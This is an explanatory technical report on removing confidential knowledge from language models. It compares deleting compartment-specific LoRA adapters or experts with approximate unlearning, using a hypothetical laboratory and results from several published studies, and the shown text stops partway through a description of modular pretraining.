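# Revoking access by deleting a compartment adapter versus approximate unlearning

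## What does it mean to withdraw a compartment's knowledge from a model?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular data from a machine-learning model after training. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, according to Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, and most of the early work responded to European privacy law, which lets people ask a company to erase data about them. A company that has trained a language model on its own confidential research can face the same problem if it loses the right to use part of that research or decides that fewer people should have it. One way to prepare is to keep each body of sensitive knowledge in a small separate set of weights, called an adapter, and delete the adapter when the knowledge must be removed. The alternative is to train one model on everything and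 later use further training to remove the unwanted part, which is called approximate unlearning.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has trained one base language model on public text. It also has three compartments, which are bodies of sensitive knowledge that only named people or AI agents may use. The optimiser compartment covers research on the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, the data pipeline compartment covers how the laboratory collects and cleans its training text, and the architecture compartment covers the design of the network. Staff use an internal assistant that draws on the compartments they have permission to use. The laboratory did the optimiser research jointly with a partner company. The partnership has now ended, and the contract requires the laboratory to stop using the joint results.

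### Why deleting the documents is not enough

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an encoding of the input text. During training, a program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. Over enough text, these adjustments encode grammar, facts and sometimes whole passages in the weights themselves, rather than in a separate file of stored documents.

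Copyright research provides the clearest evidence that weights can hold actual text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens of a book, computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved a few characters along and repeated the test to the end of the book. Most models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download, was an exception for a few titles. From the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* it produced nearly the whole book, although nobody had stored a copy in the model in any ordinary sense. This unpredictability is as much a problem for the laboratory as the memorisation, because it cannot assume either that a given optimiser memo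 left a trace in the weights or that it did not.

A fact is not stored in one place in the weights either. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two models of about eight billion weights each. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", such a model continues with "German". The researchers reran the prompt while feeding some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation) internal signals from a different prompt, about Bill Gates. This let them find a smallest set of layers that still had to process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German". The set usually contained more than one layer, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one other set of layers, deeper in the network, could do the same job. These were simple facts with one-word answers. A research group's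 know-how about optimisers is presumably spread even more widely, though the experiment did not test anything like that.

Deleting the source documents changes nothing in a model that has already trained on them. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, note that deleting a record prevents its future use but does not show whether an existing model still reflects it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast models with databases, where an administrator can find an entry and erase it. A document can be erased from a training set in the same way, but not from a trained model, so the dependable way to remove its effect is to take it out of the training set and train again. For a large model, that is often prohibitively expensive.

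### How an adapter keeps knowledge apart

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of texts and ordinarily changes all the weights. If the laboratory fine-tuned its base model this way on all three compartments, the optimiser research would be mixed in the weights with the other two compartments and with everything the base model had already learned.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids the mixing. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it to save memory and storage, with no thought of secrecy. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix W and trains a correction to it:

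W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin matrices whose product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r sets how thin they are, and the constant α scales the correction. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so every row of BA is a multiple of A. At rank 16, the correction is a sum of sixteen such matrices. This allows far fewer patterns than choosing every entry freely, but Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. Training changes A and B and leaves W unchanged.

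An adapter takes much less storage than a full copy of the model. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of the correction as the rank times the sum of the two dimensions, which at rank 16 is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original. Hu and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights. The model took up 350 gigabytes, and a rank-4 adapter for it took up 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred customised versions as one base model and a hundred adapters would therefore take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

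Published estimates of how much a language model can store suggest that one compartment's adapter, though small, has room for a good deal of the compartment's knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports estimates from about 2 bits per weight (Allen-Zhu and Li) to about 3.6 (Morris and colleagues). At those rates, the 131,072 numbers above could hold between 33 and 59 kilobytes. An adapter covering 128 such matrices, a plausible count for a mid-sized model, could hold roughly 4 to 7.5 megabytes, which is more than a thousand pages of plain text. The estimates come from whole models, so for adapters they give only an order of magnitude.

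Withdrawal depends mainly on keeping the base weights W and the adapter separate while the model runs. For an input x, the system computes Wx and (α/r)BAx and adds the results. Without the second term, the output is exactly that of the base model. The laboratory can therefore train a separate adapter on each compartment's documents, starting each from the same frozen base, and load whichever ones are needed for a question.

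*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate adapter for each group of documents that share an access rule. In the paper's hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. A selection program ranks the adapters by relevance to the question and excludes those that person may not use. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, while the finance employee's draws on payroll and supply costs.

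### Three ways to revoke access

In the laboratory's case, "revoking access" could mean any of three actions. An affected engineer could not tell them apart, because the assistant answers without the optimiser adapter after any of them.

The mildest form of withdrawal is to remove a user's permission. The laboratory removes the partner's engineers from the access list for the optimiser compartment, and the selection program stops loading that adapter for them. The laboratory's own optimiser team keeps its access. This is suitable when a person changes jobs, but not when the partnership ends, because the contract forbids the laboratory itself to use the joint results.

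Disabling the adapter goes further, because the laboratory stops loading it for everyone. The file stays on disk, and an administrator can re-enable it in moments. This helps when the laboratory suspects a leak and wants to stop all use while it investigates, but someone could steal the disk, or a later manager could put the old file back into use.

Deletion means destroying every copy of the adapter, including the one on the machines that run the assistant, any backups, any intermediate versions saved during training, and any copies that the partner received. The documents must be dealt with separately, because anyone who still has them and the base model can train a new adapter, and LoRA was designed to make that take little compute. This also helps when only a few documents need to be removed. Fleshman and colleagues discard the affected adapter and train a replacement on the documents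 that remain. In their experiments, the retrained weights were less than 0.1% of the size of the base model.

None of these actions makes people forget what they have already read. An engineer who asked the assistant last spring which optimiser settings worked best still knows the answer, and the laboratory can rely only on confidentiality agreements in such cases.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

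The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data whose effect should stay. In the running case, the forget set is the optimiser documents, and the retain set is everything else, including the public text used to train the base model and the documents of the other two compartments. Whether a removal has worked is judged by comparison with the retrained reference, the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone.

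*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as a procedure whose result has the same probability distribution as the retrained reference. The definition compares distributions because the starting values of A and the order of the documents vary from run to run, so two trainings on identical data give different weights. A removal method cannot be expected to match the weights of one particular run, but it must produce each possible outcome as often as retraining would. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that agreement on a finite list of test questions, however long, does not meet this definition. Whether deleting an adapter meets it depends on how the laboratory trained the base model and the other adapters.

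Approximate unlearning requires only that the result be close to the retrained reference. In the formal version, a distance between the two distributions must stay below a chosen tolerance. A common choice uses two parameters, ε and δ, from differential privacy. For any set of possible outcomes, the probability under unlearning may be at most e^ε times the probability under retraining, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with the two swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% more likely under unlearning than under retraining. Bogen and colleagues point out that researchers have proved such guarantees almost entirely for older kinds of model, such as classifiers, and that the proofs do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

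In practice, approximate unlearning of a language model usually means more training with no proven bound. One typical method adjusts the weights to make the forget set less likely while continuing to train normally on the retain set. This report uses the term for such methods because most of the literature does. Yoon and colleagues would reserve it for methods that aim at the retrained reference, and call the others suppression, editing or refusal training, depending on what they do. They have a point. If the laboratory trained its assistant to reply "I don't know" to every question about optimisers, the assistant would pass a forgetting test that counted correct answers, although the research might still be in the weights. It would also differ from the retrained reference, which was trained on public textbooks but not on the joint research, and would answer many of those questions fairly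 well.

Triantafillou and colleagues explain that matching the retrained reference removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. In their example, a model trained to recognise shapes still recognises circles after two are removed from its training data, because plenty of others remain, but it fails on stars if one is removed when stars are scarce. They call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, including examples outside the forget set. Most of the literature has not adopted these terms, so "exact unlearning" here keeps its usual meaning, which they call untraining.

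The distinction matters for the laboratory's contract because the partner presumably cares about the joint optimiser results wherever they appear, while exact unlearning covers only the documents in the forget set. If a memo in the data pipeline compartment quotes the winning optimiser settings, perfectly removing the optimiser documents leaves those settings in place. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the thing to be removed. How much withdrawing a compartment achieves therefore depends partly on how carefully staff originally sorted documents into compartments.

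Training on the optimiser documents may also have made the model better at optimiser design in general, beyond anything the documents state. Yoon and colleagues discuss a parallel case, a model trained without authorisation on worked mathematical reasoning. They argue that if the retrained reference lacks the resulting skill, the skill must be removed too, and that a test that only repeats questions from the removed documents would never detect whether the skill remains.

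Gulati and Wunder describe a practical way to build the retrained reference for models with adapters. They take the same base model and run the same adapter training with the same settings, but leave out the forget set. This is feasible because only the adapter needs retraining. They note that the comparison shows what the model would be like if the records had been left out of fine-tuning, but not whether the base model had already been trained on the same material.

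That limit is one of four places where the optimiser research could outlive its adapter:

- The base model may already hold it, from published papers or from internal notes that slipped into its training text.
- Merged weights contain it if an engineer added the adapter's update into the base weights to make the assistant run faster, leaving one set of numbers.
- Saved outputs keep it in reports, code and chat logs, and, as Xu and colleagues stress, in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents.
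- Descendants, such as a later model that the laboratory trained on those outputs, can carry it in their own weights.

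## When is deleting an adapter the same as never having trained on the data?

After the laboratory deletes the optimiser adapter, its assistant still has the base model, the data pipeline and architecture adapters, and the selector, the program that chooses which adapters to load for a question. The deletion is exact if what remains has the same probability distribution as an assistant built by the same procedure without the optimiser documents.

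### The independence argument

Let D_i be the documents in compartment i, and let there be n compartments. The laboratory trains the base weights W on public text and then trains every adapter by the same procedure T:

A_i = T(W, D_i, s_i)

A_i is the whole adapter of compartment i, including both of its thin matrices. The seed s_i is a random number that fixes the adapter's starting values and the order of the documents. The laboratory draws a separate seed for each adapter. The complete system is W, the adapters A_1 to A_n, and the selector.

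We can see what deleting A_k achieves by comparing the remainder with a clean build, in which the laboratory follows the same steps but never has D_k.

1. The base model trains on public text in both cases. If that text contains nothing from D_k, W has the same distribution in both.
2. For any other compartment i, the inputs to T are W, D_i and s_i. Leaving out D_k changes none of them, so for a given W the adapter A_i has the same distribution in both cases.
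3. The seeds are independent, so the probability of all the adapters together, for a given W, is the product p(A_1 | W) × … × p(A_n | W). D_k affects only the factor p(A_k | W). Ignoring A_k means summing over all its possible values, which turns that factor into 1 and leaves the others as they were.
4. If the selector is a fixed rule, such as a list of who may use which compartment, it is the same in both cases.

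The remainder therefore has exactly the same distribution as the clean build. Rerunning the clean build with the same seeds, on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, would reproduce the weights the laboratory already has on disk. Including an empty optimiser adapter in the clean build makes no difference, because an untrained adapter has no effect.

A model fine-tuned on all three compartments at once has no separate factor for each compartment that could be removed. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Training is incremental, so once a model has trained on a document, every later update depends implicitly on that document. The paper also points out that the weights cannot show whether a model trained on particular data, because models trained on different data can have the same weights. A claim that deletion is exact must therefore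 rest on how the laboratory made each part.

### How the conditions can fail

To check the conditions, the laboratory can draw an arrow from each item to everything it made using that item. Deletion is exact if no path of arrows leads from the optimiser documents to a part that remains. Xu and colleagues describe whole applications this way, with arrows for copying, derivation and possible influence, and say a removal must cover both direct and derived material. Staff can easily create a new dependency without noticing.

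The base model matters most because every adapter is built on it. If it was trained on any of the optimiser documents, only a new base model trained without them would make the removal exact.

Other adapters can also depend on the deleted one. Suppose an engineer trained the pipeline adapter with the optimiser adapter loaded because the assistant performed better that way. The pipeline adapter then contains corrections that suit a model with the optimiser research in it, even though its training set had no optimiser documents. Starting the pipeline adapter from a copy of the optimiser adapter would be worse. Deletion also fails if staff filed the same document in two compartments, because the other adapter was trained on it too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered deliberately copying data across their separately trained models to strengthen the weaker ones, and noted that each copy adds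 to the work of removal.

A selector that follows fixed rules is harmless, but a laboratory may prefer one that learns. It could train a small classifier on sample questions from all three compartments to predict which adapter suits a new question. The classifier's weights would then hold traces of the optimiser questions, perhaps including project names, and it might still send a question about one of those projects to the deleted adapter. Bourtoule and colleagues faced a similar choice when they combined the predictions of several models. They found that training a controller to weight the models improved accuracy only modestly, which did not justify retraining it after removals, so they used votes and averages instead. For adapters, the laboratory could compute each compartment's relevance score from that compartment's documents alone and delete the score along with the adapter.

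Engineers usually choose training settings, such as the adapter's rank and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), by trying several values and keeping whichever works best across all the compartments. The choice then depends partly on the optimiser documents. Bourtoule and colleagues hold such settings fixed when they define the retrained reference, so by their convention this does not count as a failure. The leak is also usually small. A choice among 16 settings can carry at most four bits of information, because four yes-or-no answers identify the winner. The same applies to mixing weights, which set how strongly each adapter counts when the assistant loads several at once, though finely tuned mixing weights can carry more.

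The optimiser compartment is an exception because its secrets are training settings. If the joint research produced a better learning-rate schedule and engineers used it to train the other two adapters, deleting the optimiser adapter would not remove the partner's result from the laboratory's training script or its effects from the other adapters that the script produced. Checking the other training sets for optimiser documents would not reveal this.

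The deleted adapter may also have influenced which data another adapter was trained on. Suppose staff asked the assistant, with the optimiser adapter loaded, which pipeline documents were worth keeping, then trained the pipeline adapter on the ones it picked. Some documents are in that training set only because the optimiser research made them look important.

Exact removal is still possible when a condition fails, but it takes more work. If the laboratory's only mistake was using the optimiser adapter to filter the pipeline documents, the architecture adapter is still clean and can stay. The laboratory has to filter the unfiltered pipeline documents again without the optimiser adapter and train a new pipeline adapter on the result. To know that this is enough, it needs a lineage record, a log of the data, weights and outputs that went into each part.

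### Removing less than a whole compartment

Deleting a whole compartment requires no training, but removing a single document means retraining its adapter on the compartment's remaining documents. Smaller compartments reduce the retraining but give each adapter less data to learn from.

Bourtoule and colleagues studied this trade-off before LoRA existed. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each shard, and combines the models' predictions. To remove a record, they retrain only the model whose shard contains it. They also divide each shard into slices, train the model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and save its weights after each stage. Retraining can then restart from the last weights saved before the record was used. For a single removal, slicing speeds up retraining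 by at most 1.5 times on average, because the later stages take the longest and nearly every removal requires repeating them.

The benefit of sharding disappears as deletion requests accumulate. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards, eight requests affect about 34% of them and 60 requests affect about 95%. This agrees with the experiments, in which sharding saved time only while there were fewer than about three requests per shard.

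With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining at removing eight records from a dataset of shopping purchases, and 2.45 times faster at removing 18 from a dataset of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder task of sorting images into 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The share of images whose correct category was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting from a model pretrained on public data largely solved this problem. In a test with ten shards and a different set of images, the same measure fell by less than one point. That result is encouraging for the laboratory, whose adapters all start from a capable base model.

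Bourtoule and colleagues also tried grouping records by how likely their owners were to withdraw them, using a simulated company with customers in three countries. This reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Compartments take this grouping further, because one contract covers all the optimiser documents. Sixty withdrawals from that compartment affect one adapter, whereas sixty withdrawals scattered across SISA's 20 shards would affect nearly all of them.

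Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later applied sharding to adapters in *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation*, which adapts a language model to predict whether a person would like a book or film. Their method, APA (Adapter Partition and Aggregation), groups the training examples by meaning, trains one LoRA adapter per group, and retrains only the adapter whose group contained the removed example. With 1,024 examples in four groups, removing one example from the film data was 3.96 times faster than retraining on everything, close to the fourfold speedup expected from retraining on a quarter of the examples.

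For each question, APA blends all four adapters into one, weighting each by how well it did on similar examples held out of training. On films, APA's predictions had an AUC (the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one) of 0.726, against 0.743 for a single adapter trained on everything and 0.704 for SISA. On books, APA scored 0.683, slightly above the single adapter's 0.674. Blending the adapters also avoids SISA's four runs of the language model per question.

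Hu, Wang and colleagues did not test whether removal was complete because they reasoned that retraining guarantees it. The way they group examples weakens that argument. Their algorithm looks at all the data together and limits the size of each group, so an example that takes the last place in one group can push another into a different group. The second example stays there even if the first is later removed. Removing all influence of the first example would require regrouping the remaining data before retraining. The effect is probably tiny, and a laboratory can avoid it by sorting documents by project or contract, regardless of what else is in the collection.

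APA still has to retrain an adapter after each removal. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T (Sequence-aware Sharded Sliced Training), which postpones retraining by doing more work in advance. Like SISA, S3T divides the data into shards and slices, but within a shard it trains different layers of the adapter on different slices. It trains the LoRA matrices in the model's final layer on slice 1, freezes them, trains those in the layer before on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone withdraws a record in slice 3, the operator switches off the matrices trained on slice 3 and all those trained afterwards. The matrices from the first two stages never used slice 3, so they still work.

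This fails if the withdrawn record is in slice 1, since every stage used it. S3T therefore trains several copies of the adapter with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1 for four slices. After a withdrawal from slice 1, the last copy keeps its training on slices 2, 3 and 4. If a record is then withdrawn from slice 2, the third copy keeps its training on slices 3 and 4. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proved that training more orders than there are slices does not increase the expected number of removals before the system needs full retraining, although it can improve the performance of what remains.

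In tests, S3T handled 1.6 times as many removals as SISA when it used eight orders, and up to three times as many in other set-ups. Over 1,000 requests on an image dataset, removal took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with full retraining as with S3T. Training the layers one at a time reduced accuracy only slightly. A 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model scored 51.6% on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test after slice-by-slice training and 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

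After S3T switches off the matrices trained on a withdrawn record, no part of the system that remains active was trained on that record. Unlike retraining without the record, however, S3T also loses some other documents, from the same slice or others, until the next full retraining. The switched-off matrices still exist, so the laboratory would have to destroy them in every copy of the adapter.

### Requests that depend on what the model revealed

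The guarantees above assume that removal requests don't depend on how training turned out. In practice, people may ask for removal because of something the model produced. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives an example in which security researchers demonstrate a privacy attack that works on members of a minority group, and people in that group then ask for removal. Such requests are called adaptive because they depend on models the operator has already published.

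Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, gave a simple example in which adaptive requests break SISA's guarantee. A dataset contains two copies of every record and is split at random into three shards. The model for each shard is a lookup table that returns the right label for records in its shard and a blank for all others. The system answers by majority vote, so it is right about a record only when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. Now suppose someone withdraws every record that the system gets right. Each remaining record has both copies in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would split the remaining records afresh and again get about two-thirds right. The unlearned system is therefore easy to tell apart from a retrained one, even though SISA was carried out correctly.

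They found the same weakness in neural networks. A network is often overconfident about examples it trained on, so they guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was surest of the correct label. They then withdrew the images assigned to half of the shards. After full retraining, the models for those shards would have a lower average accuracy than the other models about half the time. On three image datasets, SISA's models did not match this rate.

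Gupta and colleagues repair the guarantee by using differential privacy to limit how much the published answers reveal about the random seeds used in training, instead of about the data. The resulting bound has a similar form to the one for approximate unlearning, with a multiplicative factor and an additive slack. Both depend on ε²k, where k is the number of shards and ε measures how much the answers reveal. Increasing ε²k reduces the slack but raises the factor. Leaving out constants, a slack of 1% requires ε²k of about 9.2, which allows a factor of about 10,000. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings, but in their experiments, adding a modest amount of noise during training was enough to defeat the attack. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, report that definitions that ignore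 adaptive requests are still popular.

Compartments avoid the weakness in the lookup-table example because staff sort documents by subject, which leaves no random split to exploit. The seeds can still cause trouble. Suppose that one pipeline adapter in twenty, depending on its seed, happens to suggest the learning-rate schedule that was the main result of the joint optimiser research. The partner sees the assistant suggest it with only the pipeline adapter loaded, suspects a leak, and withdraws its documents. The laboratory deletes the optimiser adapter and keeps the pipeline adapter, which still suggests the schedule although it never trained on the joint research. A freshly trained pipeline adapter would suggest it only one time in twenty, so the remaining system no longer matches a clean build.

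Gupta and colleagues note that a deletion request can safely depend on the model's outputs if the deletion method relies only on random choices made after the request. The laboratory could therefore retrain the pipeline adapter with a new seed, which takes little compute for an adapter. An expiry date fixed in the contract before training also avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on the outputs.

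Deliberately chosen deletion requests can also do harm when unlearning is exact. Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, withdrew 9,000 of them in batches, and retrained from scratch after each batch. When they chose the pictures at random, the final accuracy was 83.2%. When they first withdrew the pictures that contributed most to accuracy, updating that ranking as they went, it was 62.7%. They also distinguish separate individual requests from coordinated ones, such as a guild of authors withdrawing all its members' novels. Ending the partnership would lead to a coordinated request. Exact removal guarantees that the assistant matches one built without the joint research, but such an assistant may be much worse at related work.

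### What can still be worked out from what remains

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) objects to exact methods on the grounds that, even after a perfect removal, a language model can still reveal confidential information if the other training data imply it. In the laboratory, the pipeline compartment might record how many documents each training run processed per step, and the architecture compartment might record which runs became unstable and when. An engineer with both adapters loaded could perhaps reconstruct much of the optimiser schedule from these records. A clean build would allow the same reconstruction, so deleting the adapter still meets the definition of exact unlearning.

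Their alternative is to check answers as the model produces them. A second language model, the verifier, scores each draft against a description of what the system must not reveal. If the score is too low, the first model tries again using the verifier's comments. Trial prompts determine how many attempts to allow so that, on average over similar prompts, the chance of an acceptable answer reaches a chosen level. In their tests, this reduced unlearning errors by up to 93% compared with existing methods.

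The guarantee is only as reliable as the verifier's judgement, and the method leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method could stop the assistant from stating the reconstructed schedule, which deleting the adapter cannot do. But the verifier needs a description of what to look for, so the laboratory would have to keep a description of the research it agreed to stop using.

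## What happens in experiments when the adapter is removed?

The independence argument predicts what remains after the laboratory deletes an adapter, but not how much an adapter memorises, how well it works, or what users lose when each compartment has its own adapter. Several research groups have built systems with separable parts and measured what happens when they remove one, using public web pages, news and scientific papers rather than trade secrets.

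### Completing documents after a purge

Fleshman and colleagues tested AdapterSwap on about a million pages from 21 websites, including a newspaper, a travel-booking company and a publisher of scientific journals. They treated each site as a compartment and trained a separate LoRA adapter on its pages, going through them ten times. They repeated this on four public base models with about seven billion weights each: Falcon, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

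Researchers tested recall by giving a model the first half of a page and measuring how well it predicted the second half. They used perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. They then removed pages from a site's collection, retrained that site's adapter on the rest, and repeated the test on the removed pages. In a separate test, they barred the selector from using the right site's adapter, so it loaded the one it ranked next.

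| Base model | Adapter trained on the page | Adapter retrained without the page | Site's adapter barred, another loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 28.2 |

Mistral typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 71% with the original adapter and about 6.5% after the purge. Unlike the retrained adapters, the original ones had nearly memorised their pages.

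This experiment could hardly have shown a failure, because the new adapter started from the frozen base model and never trained on the removed pages. It was therefore already the retrained reference for that site. The rise in perplexity is useful as a measure of how much the old adapter had memorised, but it does not independently confirm that the removal was complete.

Fleshman and colleagues also did not report perplexity for the base models alone, so it is unclear how much those models already knew. Public language models learn largely from web text, and these four may have trained on some of the same pages. If so, Falcon's purged score of 13.4 is probably lower than its score would be on a page it had never trained on. The laboratory could avoid this ambiguity by testing its base model on the optimiser documents before training any adapter.

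Barring the adapter is closer to the laboratory's plan to withdraw the whole optimiser compartment. For all four models, perplexity was higher in this test than after the purge, probably because the selector loaded an adapter for the wrong site, which pushed predictions towards that site's content. After the laboratory deletes the optimiser adapter, the selector might similarly send a question about optimisers to the pipeline adapter, and the answer might be worse than the base model's alone. The selector should therefore have the option of loading no adapter.

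AdapterSwap's selector also fails one of the conditions for exactness, because it keeps a faint trace of a site after that site's adapter is deleted. To build the selector, Fleshman and colleagues turned sample pages from every site into lists of 768 numbers, then used the site labels to find the combinations of those numbers that best separated the sites. Each combination therefore depends on samples from all 21 sites. Refitting the selector on the remaining sites takes little compute and removes the trace. Using the labels raised the share of pages sent to the right adapter from about half to between 69% and 81%, so a laboratory might be tempted to fit an elaborate selector or skip the refit.

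Fleshman and colleagues started every adapter from the same random seed, which they found necessary for combining adapters later. In the independence argument, each adapter had its own seed, but the argument also holds for a shared seed if the laboratory fixes it in advance. A clean build without one site's pages would start the remaining adapters from that same seed, and they would come out unchanged.

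Retraining one adapter is reportedly up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection. The saving depends on the size of the site. The smallest site had 10,630 of the 1,064,304 pages, or about 1%. An average site had about one twenty-first of them, so a saving of roughly 20 times would be more typical, because total training time barely depended on how the pages were divided.

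### Removing an expert and its row in the router

AdapterSwap selects adapters once per question, whereas a mixture-of-experts model selects which of its parts to use for every token. Each layer of such a model has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of the usual one. Each expert processes one token's internal signal at a time, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Engineers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data, so deleting one expert would leave traces of its data in the others.

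In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) changed the training so that each data owner could train an expert without seeing anyone else's data. They first trained a public model of seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then took a copy and added a second feed-forward network beside the original in every layer. The owner froze the public model's weights and trained only the new networks, on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data.

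Every owner trains against the same frozen public network, so the separately trained experts work together when combined. When Shi and colleagues left out this step in a version with four experts, the average score on 24 tasks fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router is a matrix with one row for each expert. For each token, the system multiplies every expert's row by the token's vector and uses the experts with the highest scores. An owner's row starts as the average of the embeddings of 1,000 of the owner's documents. The owner then trains the row along with the expert, while the public model's row stays frozen. Removing an expert means deleting its weights and its row. No other row or expert depended on the owner's data, so the removal meets the conditions for exactness if the public model wasn't trained on that data either.

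The complete system had eight experts: the public one and seven trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the system got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. In the news test, a model continued an article from its first 32 tokens, and a second language model graded the result from 0 to 100. The public model alone, which had not trained on the news set, scored 76.0, and the complete system scored 80.7. Because the gap was only 4.7 points, the test could provide little evidence that removing the expert had removed specific knowledge.

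The news set contains the documents that a classifier labelled as news articles and removed from a large web collection. Any article that the classifier missed stayed in the public model's training data. Removing the expert is therefore exact for the documents in the news set, but not for news in general. The laboratory faces the same limit if it sorts its research notes with a classifier.

An optional last step makes removal inexact. Shi and colleagues found that tuning the router after combining the experts could improve it. First, each owner trains a classifier to tell its private documents from public ones, and uses it to pick the public documents most like the private set. The tuning then adjusts all the router's rows together on these documents and other public text, with every expert in place.

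After this step, the code expert's row depends on the news set in two ways. The news set helped determine which public documents were used for tuning, and the news expert was competing for tokens while the code row changed. Deleting the news expert and its row does not undo either effect. The affected part is small, about a million numbers in a system of 37 billion, but it no longer has the same distribution as in a clean build.

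The tuning raised the average score on 31 tasks only from 51.3 to 52.4, about as small a gain as Bourtoule and colleagues got from a trained controller. A laboratory that wants this gain can repeat the tuning after each deletion, leaving out the deleted expert and the documents chosen for it. Shi and colleagues used 5 billion tokens for the tuning and 50 billion to train each expert.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could extract training documents from the weights. They took the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, generated ten continuations of each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a dense model (one without separate experts) trained further on the mathematics set, and 0.7% from the combined system with its mathematics expert. They also extracted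 0.1% from the public model, which had not trained on the set, because some openings allow only one likely continuation. An auditor who tests the laboratory's assistant after a deletion should therefore compare its extraction rate with that of a model that never trained on the deleted data, instead of expecting zero.

### Comparing removal with never having trained on the data

A stricter experiment compares the model left after a removal with a separate model trained without the sensitive data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* for four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that is rare in ordinary training data. They used Lisp to represent a company's private code, which makes it the closest match to the laboratory's problem. The general data, called the core, was 16 billion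 tokens of web text, scientific papers and code in other languages. Each subject added about 40 million tokens.

They trained models of 800 million weights and compared several ways to control which subjects a model knows:

- **Data filtering** trains one model on the core alone and a separate model on the core plus each subject. The sensitive subjects are missing from the start, but this takes five training runs.
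- **Per-domain LoRA** trains a base model on the core alone, freezes it, and then trains one LoRA adapter per subject.
- **GRAM** (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) trains on everything in a single run while steering what the model learns about each subject into its own removable module.
- **MaxEnt** takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to be as unsure as possible about the subjects to be removed. It is a form of approximate unlearning.

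GRAM adds a small feed-forward network, called a module, for each subject beside the main network in every layer. When training on a virology paper, it runs the main network and the virology module together and computes the gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to improve the prediction. It always applies the gradient to the virology module, but only sometimes to the core weights, which every subject shares. When training on general text, it always updates the core, and sometimes also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with modules present. An operator removes a subject by switching off its module.

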